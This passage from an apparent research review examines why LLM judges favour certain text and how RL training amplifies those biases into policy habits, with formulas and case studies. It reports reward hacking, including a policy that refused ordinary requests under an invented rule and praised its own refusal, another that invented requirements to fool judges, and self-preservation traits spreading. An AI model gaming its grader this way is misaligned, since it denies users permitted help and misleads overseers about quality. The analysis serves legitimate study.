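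They then checked how much of the family preference went along with this difference. In a regression that controlled for answer quality and length, coming from the judge's family had a coefficient of 0.299, or 35% higher odds of winning. When they added the difference in log-probability between the two answers, the coefficient fell by 61% to 0.116, or 12% higher odds. Predictability also mattered in its own right, as each one-standard-deviation increase in an answer's log-probability advantage over its rival raised its odds of winning by about 15%.

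A third factor could produce the 61% drop in the family coefficient, so the drop does not establish that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Suppose a judge favours lists, and its whole family writes lists because of shared training. Lists will then be easy for the judge to predict, and adding log-probability to the regression would shrink the family coefficient even if predictability never changed a verdict. Predictable text may also be better in ways that the quality controls miss. Finally, coefficients in this kind of regression depend partly on which other variables are present, so the size of the drop cannot be read directly as a share. Awuni and colleagues call the 61% figure a description and suggest the missing experiment, which is to vary how predictable an answer is while holding its quality fixed.

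Two other results suggest that familiarity is not the whole explanation. Pombal and colleagues sorted the answers each judge read into four groups by perplexity. If predictability explained all self-preference, the ratio within each group should be close to 1. In the most predictable group it was 1.03 on medical advice and 0.94 on IFEval, but 1.48 on code. The other groups contained too few of the judges' own answers to be informative. This control is loose, though, because a quarter of all answers covers a wide range of perplexity, and a judge's own code may still be the most predictable in its group.

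*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested whether perplexity explains a judge's preference for answers in English. For the judge M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between the difference in perplexity and the preference was only −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Even at the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

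### Style, training data and character

Another way to test these explanations is to change the text or the judge and see whether the bias changes. Chen and colleagues, who developed the DBG score, had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style. An "attractive" style reduced the Llama 3.1 8B base model's score against the 70B version from 18.7 to 7.2 points. A humorous style reduced Qwen2.5 7B's score against Qwen2.5 72B from 8.4 to 5.9 points.

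Style probably contributes to the bias, but the drop for Llama may overstate its effect. Part of a weak judge's DBG score can come from guessing, as with the smallest Qwen model. If DeepSeek-V3's rewriting also improved the weak judge's answers, the score would fall even if the judge had not changed.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same 200,000 conversations. Llama's score fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. The developers' instruction-tuned versions, which were trained on different data, scored 6.1 and 7.6. (The paper apparently mislabels the starting models as these versions.) Shared training makes two models write more alike, makes each model's text more predictable to the other and makes their standards of judgement more similar, so familiarity and shared taste could each explain the drop. A preference that depends on who wrote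 the answer explains it less well, unless the models could no longer tell their answers apart.

The same paper examined attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the prompt influences the model's processing, in two Llama judges. Each judge gave its own answers more attention than the other judge gave them. But a model can attend closely to a flaw as well as to a strength, so this doesn't explain why the judge favours its own answers.

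Some of the preference that survives rewriting may come from content. A reader commenting on an Effective Altruism Forum post that shares the recognition paper's title, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, pointed out that a judge implicitly has to answer the question itself to grade an answer, so it tends to agree with its own earlier answer. Rewriting that answer humorously would not remove the agreement.

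*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) compared judges that developers had trained to have different characters, meaning different dispositions and values. Judges with different characters scored identical stories differently, but they only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or model family. They were also no better at recognising the character of a model that wrote a story when it came from their own family. A developer who tests a judge only for self-preference could therefore miss a large effect of its character on the rewards.

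### What each explanation predicts for training

The explanations lead to different expectations about two common precautions and about what happens to a policy that learns from the judge.

| Why the judge favours the text | Hiding names | Rewriting answers in one style | Effect on a policy trained on the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| It recognises its own writing | Fails if the style reveals the author | Helps if it removes the clues | Little, unless the policy's text passes for the judge's |
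| It finds the text predictable | No help | Helps if it makes the answers equally predictable | The text becomes more predictable to the judge |
| It likes the style | No help | Helps | The policy adopts the style |
| It agrees with the content | No help | Little help | The policy adopts the judge's conclusions, including its mistakes |

Familiarity has the broadest support because it fits how judges treat their own text, text by related models and text by unrelated models. The evidence is still correlational, and familiarity probably works alongside taste and agreement. Recognition has some support from fine-tuning and from code, but it cannot easily explain why judges favour student models they fail to identify.

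If familiarity is a cause of the bias, the bias could grow during training even when the judge and the policy start out unrelated. Suppose the policy can explain something in two equally good ways, and one wording is more predictable to the judge. That wording earns a higher reward and becomes more common. Over thousands of prompts, the policy's text would move towards what the judge might write, and the judge would begin to favour it as it would text from a related model. A bias test run before training would then understate the bias afterwards.

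In GRPO, this pressure should weaken once all the answers to a prompt are about equally predictable, because only differences among those answers affect training. The same judge would still favour the policy's answers when comparing them with another model's.

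## How does a judge's bias become a trained model's habit?

A judge has a mild bias if, when choosing between two equally good answers, it picks the one with a bulleted list 60% of the time. A policy trained on its verdicts can end up using lists in more than 90% of its answers. The example below shows how this can happen to a policy that starts with lists in 20% of its answers. It assumes at first that lists don't affect the quality of an answer.

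### From a mild preference to a strong habit

Training first fits a reward model to the judge's labels. In the standard reward model, an answer that scores δ points higher than another is preferred with odds of e^δ to 1. The judge prefers the list with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, so δ = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. The fitted reward model therefore gives an answer with a list about 0.405 points more than an equally good answer in prose.

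Training then looks for the policy with the highest average reward after the KL penalty. The penalty is β times the average of ln(new probability ÷ starting probability), so each answer has a net score:

net score = reward − β × ln(new probability ÷ starting probability)

At the optimum, all answers to a prompt have the same net score. If answer A's were higher than answer B's, the policy could improve by moving a little probability from B to A. This lowers A's net score and raises B's, so the gain runs out when the two are equal. Solving for the new probability gives:

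new probability = starting probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. A bonus of δ for lists therefore multiplies the odds of a list by exp(δ/β).

With β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(0.405/0.1), or 1.5¹⁰, which is about 57.7. The odds of a list rise from 0.25 (20 to 80) to 0.25 × 57.7 ≈ 14.4, so the share of lists rises from 20% to 14.4/15.4, or about 93.5%. DPO has the same optimum, so in theory a developer who skips the reward model and trains directly on the labels gets the same result.

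### When does training amplify the bias?

Any rise above 20% reproduces the judge's bias. Training amplifies the bias if the policy goes beyond the judge's own preference, and 60% is a natural threshold for that here. The same judge can produce either result, depending on β.

| β | Odds of a list multiplied by | Final share of answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36% |
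| 0.2 | 7.6 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 93.5% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.9% |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the policy matches the reward model's preference exactly only if β is 1 and the starting model favours neither answer. Under those conditions, lists in our example would go from 50% to 60%. But if training has no penalty and 51% of raters prefer one answer, the optimal policy gives that answer every time.

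Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by a number has the same effect as dividing β by that number, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 9 and adds half a point for a list. With β = 0.1, the share of answers with lists rises from 20% to 97%. If the developer first divides the scores by 9 to run from 0 to 1, the share rises only to 30%.

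The trained model's habits also depend on the starting model. If the judge scores answers the same with or without lists, the share with lists stays at 20% for any β, because equal rewards leave the starting proportions unchanged, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. A feature the starting model never uses stays at zero, but a rare one can spread. With the multiplier of 57.7, a feature in 1% of starting answers ends up in 37% of the trained model's answers.

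Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested part of this theory on real reward models. For each prompt in a set where the user makes a mistake, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of samples made endorsement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The experiment did not test the formula's prediction of how large the change would be.

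### Choosing the best of eight answers

The simplest training method fine-tunes the policy on the best of several answers and has no β. Suppose 20% of answers contain a list, and the judge always picks an answer with a list when there is one. The chance that none of eight samples contains a list is 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so about 83% of the selected answers contain one. Fine-tuning on these answers and repeating the selection would put lists in almost every answer.

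When answers are equally good, a reward model fitted to the labels of a judge that picks the list 60% of the time favors lists as consistently as a judge that always picks them. The reward model gives every list the same bonus, so the highest-scoring of eight such answers contains a list whenever any of them does, even if the bonus is only 0.001.

If the judge instead chooses directly from the eight answers, and is 1.5 times as likely to pick any given list as any given prose answer, lists rise only to about 26%. The rise is larger with the reward model because training averages out the judge's randomness but keeps its bias.

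### How GRPO magnifies a small bonus

GRPO computes an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a judge gives eight equally good answers the same score, except that it adds 0.01 to the four that contain lists. Each score is then 0.005 above or below the average, and the standard deviation is also 0.005, so the answers with lists get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. The advantages would be the same if the judge added a whole point instead of 0.01.

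Training reinforces each answer that contains a list even more strongly when lists are rare. If only two of the eight answers contain one, those two get +1.73 each and the other six get −0.58. Rounding scores to whole numbers might erase a bonus of 0.01, but the averaged scores that Liu and colleagues used, such as 7.4, can preserve it.

According to the formula for KL-penalised training, a reward bonus of 0.01 for lists with β = 0.1 would raise the share of answers with lists only from 20% to about 22%. That formula does not apply unchanged to GRPO. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that when answers are compared in groups of two, the size of the reward gap has no effect, and only which answer has the higher reward matters.

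In most groups, the answers also differ in quality. If those differences give the rewards a standard deviation of 2, the bonus of 0.01 adds only 0.005 to a list's advantage. The effect of a bias in GRPO therefore depends on its size relative to the other differences in the group. If training makes the answers more alike in quality, the same bonus should have more influence.

Random scoring errors grow in the same way, and *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a study of image generators, calls the result an "illusory advantage". The variant Dr. GRPO subtracts the average but does not divide, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. Without the division, the advantages in the example would be ±0.005 instead of ±1.

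*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested training without the division. With a learned reward model, removing it raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval from 57.0% to 61.2% and made its answers slightly more varied. The length-corrected win rate also rose, from 48.7% to 52.6%, so longer answers probably don't explain the gain, though GPT-4o was the judge and may have other biases. In mathematics, where the rewards were exact, the division made little difference.

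*AlphaBet* (2026) found a more systematic distortion in a model trained to forecast events. The rewards were designed to encourage honest probabilities, but dividing by the standard deviation made the model's probabilities too extreme, although the model still picked the right outcome about as often. Neither experiment added a known bias, such as a bonus for lists, so they support the mechanism but don't measure how much a judge's bias grows.

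### What can weaken or strengthen the effect?

The 93.5% figure assumes that lists have no effect on quality. If lists make answers worse by 0.405 points of reward, the loss cancels the bonus and the share stays at 20%. Quality differences unrelated to lists weaken the effect in best-of-eight selection, where a much better prose answer can beat a list, and in GRPO, where a wider spread of quality makes the bonus smaller relative to the standard deviation. They do not weaken it in the KL formula, because they change the weight of list and prose answers by the same factor.

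The calculation also assumes that every list gets the same bonus. With β = 0.1, a uniform bonus of 0.1 would raise the share of lists from 20% to 40%. If instead nine lists in ten get nothing and the tenth gets a full point, the average bonus is the same, but the share rises to 99.8% because the policy concentrates on the few lists that the judge overrates. Shapira and colleagues warn that strong optimisation depends heavily on such extreme rewards, so the average gap can be misleading. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty does not solve the problem when very large reward errors are common enough.

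Real features also occur together. A list may make an answer longer, and longer answers may sound more confident, so a bonus for one feature can make the others more common too. Lamparth and colleagues saw a related effect when they penalised length in GRPO. The answers became shorter, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

The formula describes the end of training, which a real run may never reach. Lamparth and colleagues used β = 0.02. At that value, a bonus of 0.405 would in theory put lists in practically every answer. With a penalty this small, the length of the training run may limit the habit more than the penalty does.

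Under the idealised conditions in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at a constant rate. If the first 100 steps of training without a penalty multiply the odds of a list by 1.5, then 1,000 steps multiply them by 1.5¹⁰, the same factor as full training with β = 0.1. Stopping early therefore limits the habit, but Xiao and colleagues point out that it does not remove the distortion, because training still moves toward the same biased target.

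Like stopping early, a larger β limits what the policy learns about quality. With β = 1, the share of lists rises only to 27%, but an answer gains just as little if the judge prefers it 60% of the time for being better. Mixing in a reward that ignores lists is more selective. If a judge and a program that checks correctness each supply half of the reward, the bonus for lists halves and the share of lists falls from 93.5% to 65%, while a correct answer can still be rewarded by both.

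### Which biases can become habits?

A bias can become a habit only if the policy can earn a higher reward by writing differently. Length and layout qualify, because the policy can add padding or turn a paragraph into a list. The policy can also learn to avoid features that the judge scores lower. If the judge picked the list in only 40% of otherwise equal pairs, full training with β = 0.1 would cut lists from 20% of answers to 0.4%. The recent judges that penalise padding could therefore make a policy too brief if they also penalise length that a reader needs.

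Self-preference and family preference are more complicated because the policy cannot change who wrote its answers. In GRPO, all the answers in a group come from the policy, so a bonus for its authorship raises every score equally and cancels out. But phrasing and style vary within a group, so the policy can still move towards those the judge favours.

Preference data often contains answers from several models. If the judge overrates answers from a related model, DPO teaches the policy to write more like that model. This happens whether the judge recognised the model or merely favoured its style, because the policy learns from the text of the winning answers.

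Position bias usually cannot become a habit, because the policy does not control where its answer appears in the judge's prompt. When the order is shuffled, no feature of the text predicts which answer benefits, so the policy cannot learn to exploit the bias. The exception is a fixed order that always favours the same model's answers.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

If a judge's only fault were a fixed bonus for lists, the damage would be limited, because a policy that already used lists in every answer could gain nothing more from the bonus. Real judges have many faults, including some that nobody has tested for, and training can lead a policy to exploit them. Researchers call it reward over-optimisation when the training score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls.

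Liu and colleagues produced this effect under controlled conditions. They treated gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge, used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges, and then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, they eventually gave most policies the maximum score of 9. The same policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose for a while and then fell substantially. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

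Policies trained with reasoning judges also kept scoring higher with gpt-oss-120b, the judge meant to measure their quality, but their answers were not necessarily good. One Llama policy had learned to exploit a flaw in that judge by refusing ordinary requests, inventing a rule that forbade them and then praising its own refusal. Liu and colleagues found this strategy throughout the 100 answers they read.

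A common response is to collect new labels on the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels in place of human raters.

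Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, especially when each new reward model was trained on the labels from all rounds so far. For most methods the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Restarting the policy from the original model each time was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised.

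Retraining helped in this experiment because the model that defined quality also supplied the new labels, so those labels could correct the small reward models' mistakes. They could not have corrected a bias in the labeller. If our judge labels every round, each time it prefers the list in 60% of pairs where both responses are equally good, and the new reward model learns the same bonus for lists.

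Whether the habit keeps growing depends on where each round of training starts. With β = 1, one round raises the share of lists from 20% to 27%. If each later round starts from the latest policy and measures the KL penalty from there, the odds of a list grow by another factor of 1.5 per round, and the share reaches 36%, 46% and 56% after the second, third and fourth rounds. If each round restarts from the original model, the share stays at 27%.

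## What have models learned from biased judges?

In theory, a small bias in a judge can become a strong tendency in the policy trained with it. To show that this has happened in a real training run, researchers need to measure both the judge's bias and the change in the policy, then test whether one caused the other, ideally by retraining with only the judge or its labels changed. Few studies do all of this. Many show only that a policy changed when trained with a judge that was plausibly biased, so the change could have had other causes.

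### Longer answers

Length was the first of these habits that researchers studied closely. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that gains in reward came largely from longer answers and traced this to the reward models, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) in its review of machine-written code. Lamparth and colleagues write that by 2024 researchers had also reported growing verbosity in models trained with DPO.

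*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) tested whether a reward model's bias toward lists and bold type carries over to a chat model trained with it. The researchers built several reward models from the same preference data, adding a small set of examples with lists or bold type to some of them (0.7% or 1.4% of the data), and used them to train a Llama 3 8B chat model with DPO. The chat model already used lists and bold type often, and training made both more common. Bold type increased more with the reward model that had extra bold examples, so the bias in the reward caused part of the change. But both features also became more common with the reward model that had no added examples, so leaving those examples out would not have prevented the increase.

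Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) report more recent measurements of length in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. They trained two Qwen3 models on chat prompts with GRPO, using a public reward model from the Skywork series. They also tried a version in which an answer's reward shrinks as the answer gets longer relative to the others in its group.

| Policy | Arena-Hard score | Tokens per answer | AlpacaEval score | Tokens per answer |
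|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3 4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3 4B, GRPO with scaled reward | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3 8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3 8B, GRPO with scaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary GRPO at least doubled the length of answers on both benchmarks. Most of the extra text was unnecessary for scoring well on them, because the policies trained with the scaled reward scored as well or better with far fewer tokens.

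Li, Lou and colleagues attribute the growth to the reward model's preference for length, but they did not measure that preference, and other tests of Skywork models have had mixed results. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found the same reward model highly susceptible to several biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested a Skywork model of the same size, possibly the same one, on school mathematics. That model picked the correct answer 75.2% of the time when it was the concise one and 67.7% when it was the verbose one, so it slightly favoured brevity on those questions. A reward model could favour long answers in chat and short ones in mathematics, but nobody has shown that this one does.

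The training algorithm can also make answers longer. A common version of the GRPO formula averages over the tokens in an answer. If a poor answer has an advantage of −1, training pushes each of its tokens down by 1/500 when the answer has 500 tokens, but only by 1/1,000 when it has 1,000. Long poor answers are therefore penalized less per token than short ones, whatever the judge prefers. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites this effect as a possible cause of needlessly long code. Li, Lou and colleagues' formula doesn't average this way, so the effect probably doesn't explain why their models' answers grew longer.

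The training data also affects length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a model whose answers grew longer when it was trained on two datasets together, but became much shorter when the same algorithm trained it on only one of them. So although the Qwen3 models' answers did grow longer, the cause is uncertain. The scaled-reward result shows that changing the reward can stop this growth, but it doesn't show that the original reward caused it. A better test would keep the algorithm and prompts fixed and swap in a reward model with a known, different length bias.

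Length growth may also be hard to see in released models, because developers suppress it. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), on a large open-weight model from Moonshot AI, notes that reinforcement learning often makes answers much longer. Moonshot therefore set a maximum length for each type of task, and cut off and penalised any answer that exceeded it. A policy trained this way could still give fairly short answers even if its judge favoured long ones.

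### A better judge, and better deception

The experiment by Liu and colleagues at Meta comes closer to testing the link because it varies only the judge. They trained small Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 scores from gpt-oss-120b, the gold-standard judge. Some learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to reason first, by imitating gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores. Each judge supplied the reward for policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps.

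As described earlier, the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the policies eventually fell when the training judge did not reason, but kept rising when that judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b how to reason.

The table compares each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set with what happened to the policies. Agreement is scaled so that 100 is complete agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | How gpt-oss-120b scored the policies |
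|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Similar decline |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Similar decline |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Similar decline |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Kept rising |

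A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on the test set was a poor predictor of what happened in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet only training with the smaller judge produced policies that gpt-oss-120b continued to rate highly. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised agreement slightly but did not prevent the decline in its ratings. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Mahmoud and colleagues also saw policies exploit rubrics, meeting the letter of the rubric while the overall quality of their answers dropped.

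The rising scores in the last two rows were not a success either. They climbed slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, which suggests that the policies had found a strategy. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests under an invented rule and praise the refusal, as described earlier.

This strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the experiment. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts.

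A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3's 86.8%. Its answers included made-up requirements, which they then met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own. A developer relying on the leaderboard would have ranked this 8-billion-parameter model among the best in the world.

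Warnings in the judge's prompt did not help. Liu and colleagues had seen similar tricks in early trials and wrote the original prompt to guard against them. They later added rules aimed at this exact pattern, but it still misled gpt-oss-120b.

The most likely reason the trick transferred from the small judges to the large one is that the small judges copied gpt-oss-120b's blind spots along with its reasoning, so an answer that fooled them also fooled it. This would explain why judges that learned to reason without copying did not produce the effect, but not why GPT-4.1 was also fooled, unless the same blind spots are common among judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does list self-certification, along with verbosity and sycophancy, among the biases that can enter a judge's rewards.

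The experiment therefore measures how the policies changed and shows that the change depends on the judge. It doesn't trace the change to a previously measured bias, because the researchers discovered the judge's weakness through the policy that exploited it. The effect also varied by policy, and those built on Qwen models did not reach similar scores on Arena-Hard.

### What a gap between two judges can reveal

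Researchers now commonly detect such problems by comparing the training judge with a stronger one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps, using a stronger judge from another model family. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge shifts that judge's scores by a constant, so it cannot make one judge's scores rise over training while the other's fall.

That is true of a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount, but not of one that overrates answers with a particular feature. Suppose the training judge adds one point for a list, lists make answers 0.3 points worse, and training raises the share of answers with lists from 20% to 90%. The average bonus rises by 0.7 points while true quality drops by 0.21, so the training judge's average score rises by 0.49 while the better judge's falls. The two judges' scores can therefore diverge because of an ordinary bias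 towards lists as well as an elaborate deception, and someone has to read the answers to find out which it is.

Parallel curves are no guarantee of safety, as the reasoning judges showed, because both judges may have the same weakness.

A judge's weakness may also have no effect if the policy never produces answers that exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used tests of a judge to predict which of its errors a policy would exploit, and recorded the predictions before training. In most runs, the policy had first been fine-tuned to give some answers of the relevant kinds. One policy without this fine-tuning was trained against a judge included as a positive control, meaning that exploitation was expected. It produced only five answers of the relevant kinds in 76,800 attempts, and none of those kinds became common. This fits the theory that training amplifies what a policy already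 does, so testing the judge alone is not enough to predict which biases will matter.

### Habits from an unbiased judge

A policy can also learn a pointless habit from a judge that disfavors it. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) demonstrated this with the word "AI".

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on prompts containing "can you" so that about half of its answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the model's answers to each of 5,120 prompts by how helpful and harmless they were. The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked answers to each prompt became a preference pair.

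When two answers had similar content and differed mainly in whether they mentioned "AI", GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word 79.4% of the time. But in the preference data, the word appeared more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones. In 41.2% of pairs only the preferred answer contained it, while in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. When people labelled pairs by the same procedure, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.

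The preference labels record which answer won but not why, so a reward model fitted to them learned to reward the keyword as well as quality. On new pairs with similar content, it scored the answer with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time, and by 0.61 points on average. Reinforcement learning and DPO both raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19.4% to 100%. This is close to what the formula for KL-penalised training predicts. At β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.61 points multiplies the odds of the keyword by about 446, which would raise its share from 19.4% to 99%.

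Unlike judge bias, this problem originates in the answers being compared. Suppose every answer that correctly blames the starch for stale bread happens to end with "Happy baking!", and no wrong answer does. A fair judge will prefer the answers with the farewell because they are correct, but a reward model may learn to reward the farewell too. Testing the judge on matched pairs would reveal no bias, and replacing it with a better judge or with people would produce much the same data. If the judge were biased, it would fail the matched test, and a fairer judge would produce different labels.

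The keyword might spread because the reward model learns to score it higher, or because training selects better answers that also contain it. Hahm and colleagues found evidence of both. They selected answers with four independent reward models, all of which scored answers without the keyword higher on matched pairs. The share of answers with the keyword still increased, because the better answers happened to contain it.

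To test the other route separately, the researchers took two ordinary models whose good answers were no more likely than their poor ones to mention "AI", and trained them on rewards learned from the skewed preference data. The share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3 4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama 3.2 3B. When the researchers instead used an independent reward model to choose from larger sets of these models' answers, the share fell slightly. A reward model can therefore pass the habit to a policy even when that policy's better answers don't favor the keyword, though the effect was much smaller than in the original policy.

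The experiment is the most complete of the studies here because it measures the preferences of the labeller, the reward model and the policy, and tests the links between them. Its weakness is that the researchers deliberately created the connection between keyword and quality, so it doesn't show whether such connections arise in ordinary training.

Even a weak connection can have this effect, which matters because extreme cases may be rare. When answers with the keyword were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 answers still raised the share containing it from 11.0% to 33.2%. The share did not rise when answers with and without the keyword were about equally good. The effect also appeared in ordinary preference data once skewed pairs made up 5% of the total. Harmful features can become more common in the same way. Hahm and colleagues repeated the selection test with nine other traits,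 including brand promotion, sexist claims and a wish for self-preservation, and all nine became more common.

### OpenAI's creature words

Production models can seldom be studied in this way, but OpenAI has published an investigation of ChatGPT. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the model began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. Its use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and rose by a larger amount with GPT-5.4.

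The habit was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. Nerdy's instructions, which asked for playful language, explained part of this. To find what else contributed, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

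That figure is the share of datasets in which the words went with a higher score. It does not measure how much higher the scores were. OpenAI also does not say how it computed the reward. A language-model judge may have scored the style against a description, or the scores may have come from a reward model or something else. The case shows what a skewed reward can do in production, but it is evidence about language-model judges only if one of them gave the scores.

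The comparison also does not prove that the reward favoured the creatures themselves. Outputs that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The words may have been correlated with the desired style, just as "AI" was correlated with quality in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues. To separate the two, OpenAI would have needed to remove the goblins from playful answers and score those answers again.

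The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training the words also became more frequent without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions doubled with the Nerdy prompt, they nearly doubled without it, from a lower starting point. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a change learned in one setting can easily show up in the other.

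GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many examples containing them in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, which also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes the words more common, some of the model's outputs become training data, and the next model learns the words directly from that text.

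The reuse of outputs is a plausible explanation, but OpenAI's account does not isolate its effect. GPT-5.5 began training before the company had found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly. Training a copy of GPT-5.5 without the creature examples would show how much they contributed, but OpenAI reports no such test.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The instruction bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

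Mentions of goblins are easy to notice and count, but their link to a particular reward emerged only after the larger rise with GPT-5.4, several releases after the habit began. Complaints from users helped reveal it. A slight increase in confidence or agreeableness would have been much harder to spot.

### A side effect that Kimi's developers expected

Moonshot names confidence as a possible side effect of the reward it used to train Kimi K2. For tasks without a checkable answer, the model wrote several answers, then acted as its own critic and compared them in pairs using a set of rubrics. The general rubrics rewarded clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. Moonshot included two stricter rules to stop the policy from exploiting the critic. An answer must not open by praising the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is good.

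The second rule targets the kind of self-praise that Liu and colleagues later saw in their policies. But the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* warns that the rubrics may favour answers that "appear confident and assertive", even when the question is ambiguous. It attributes this to the strict rules, which discourage disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", and to the general ones, which reward a single, decisive answer. As a result, the model may sometimes overstate its certainty.

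The two strict rules, as printed, do not mention disclaimers, so any penalty for disclaimers must come from rules that Moonshot left out or from the critic's broad reading of the ones it was given. Either way, the bias would come partly from the instructions, and a critic that followed them more faithfully could make it worse.

Moonshot presents this as a risk but reports no measurement of it, either in the critic's verdicts or in the finished model. The company could check fairly simply by comparing how often the model is right with how certain it sounds, before and after this stage of training.

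### Learning to aim for the grader

In all the cases so far, the policy could have acquired its habit because certain kinds of text earned more reward, without having any concept of a judge. A capable model might instead learn to work out what its grader favors and then produce it. It could then cater to a judge's bias as soon as it learned of that bias, without first being rewarded for doing so.

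In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI.

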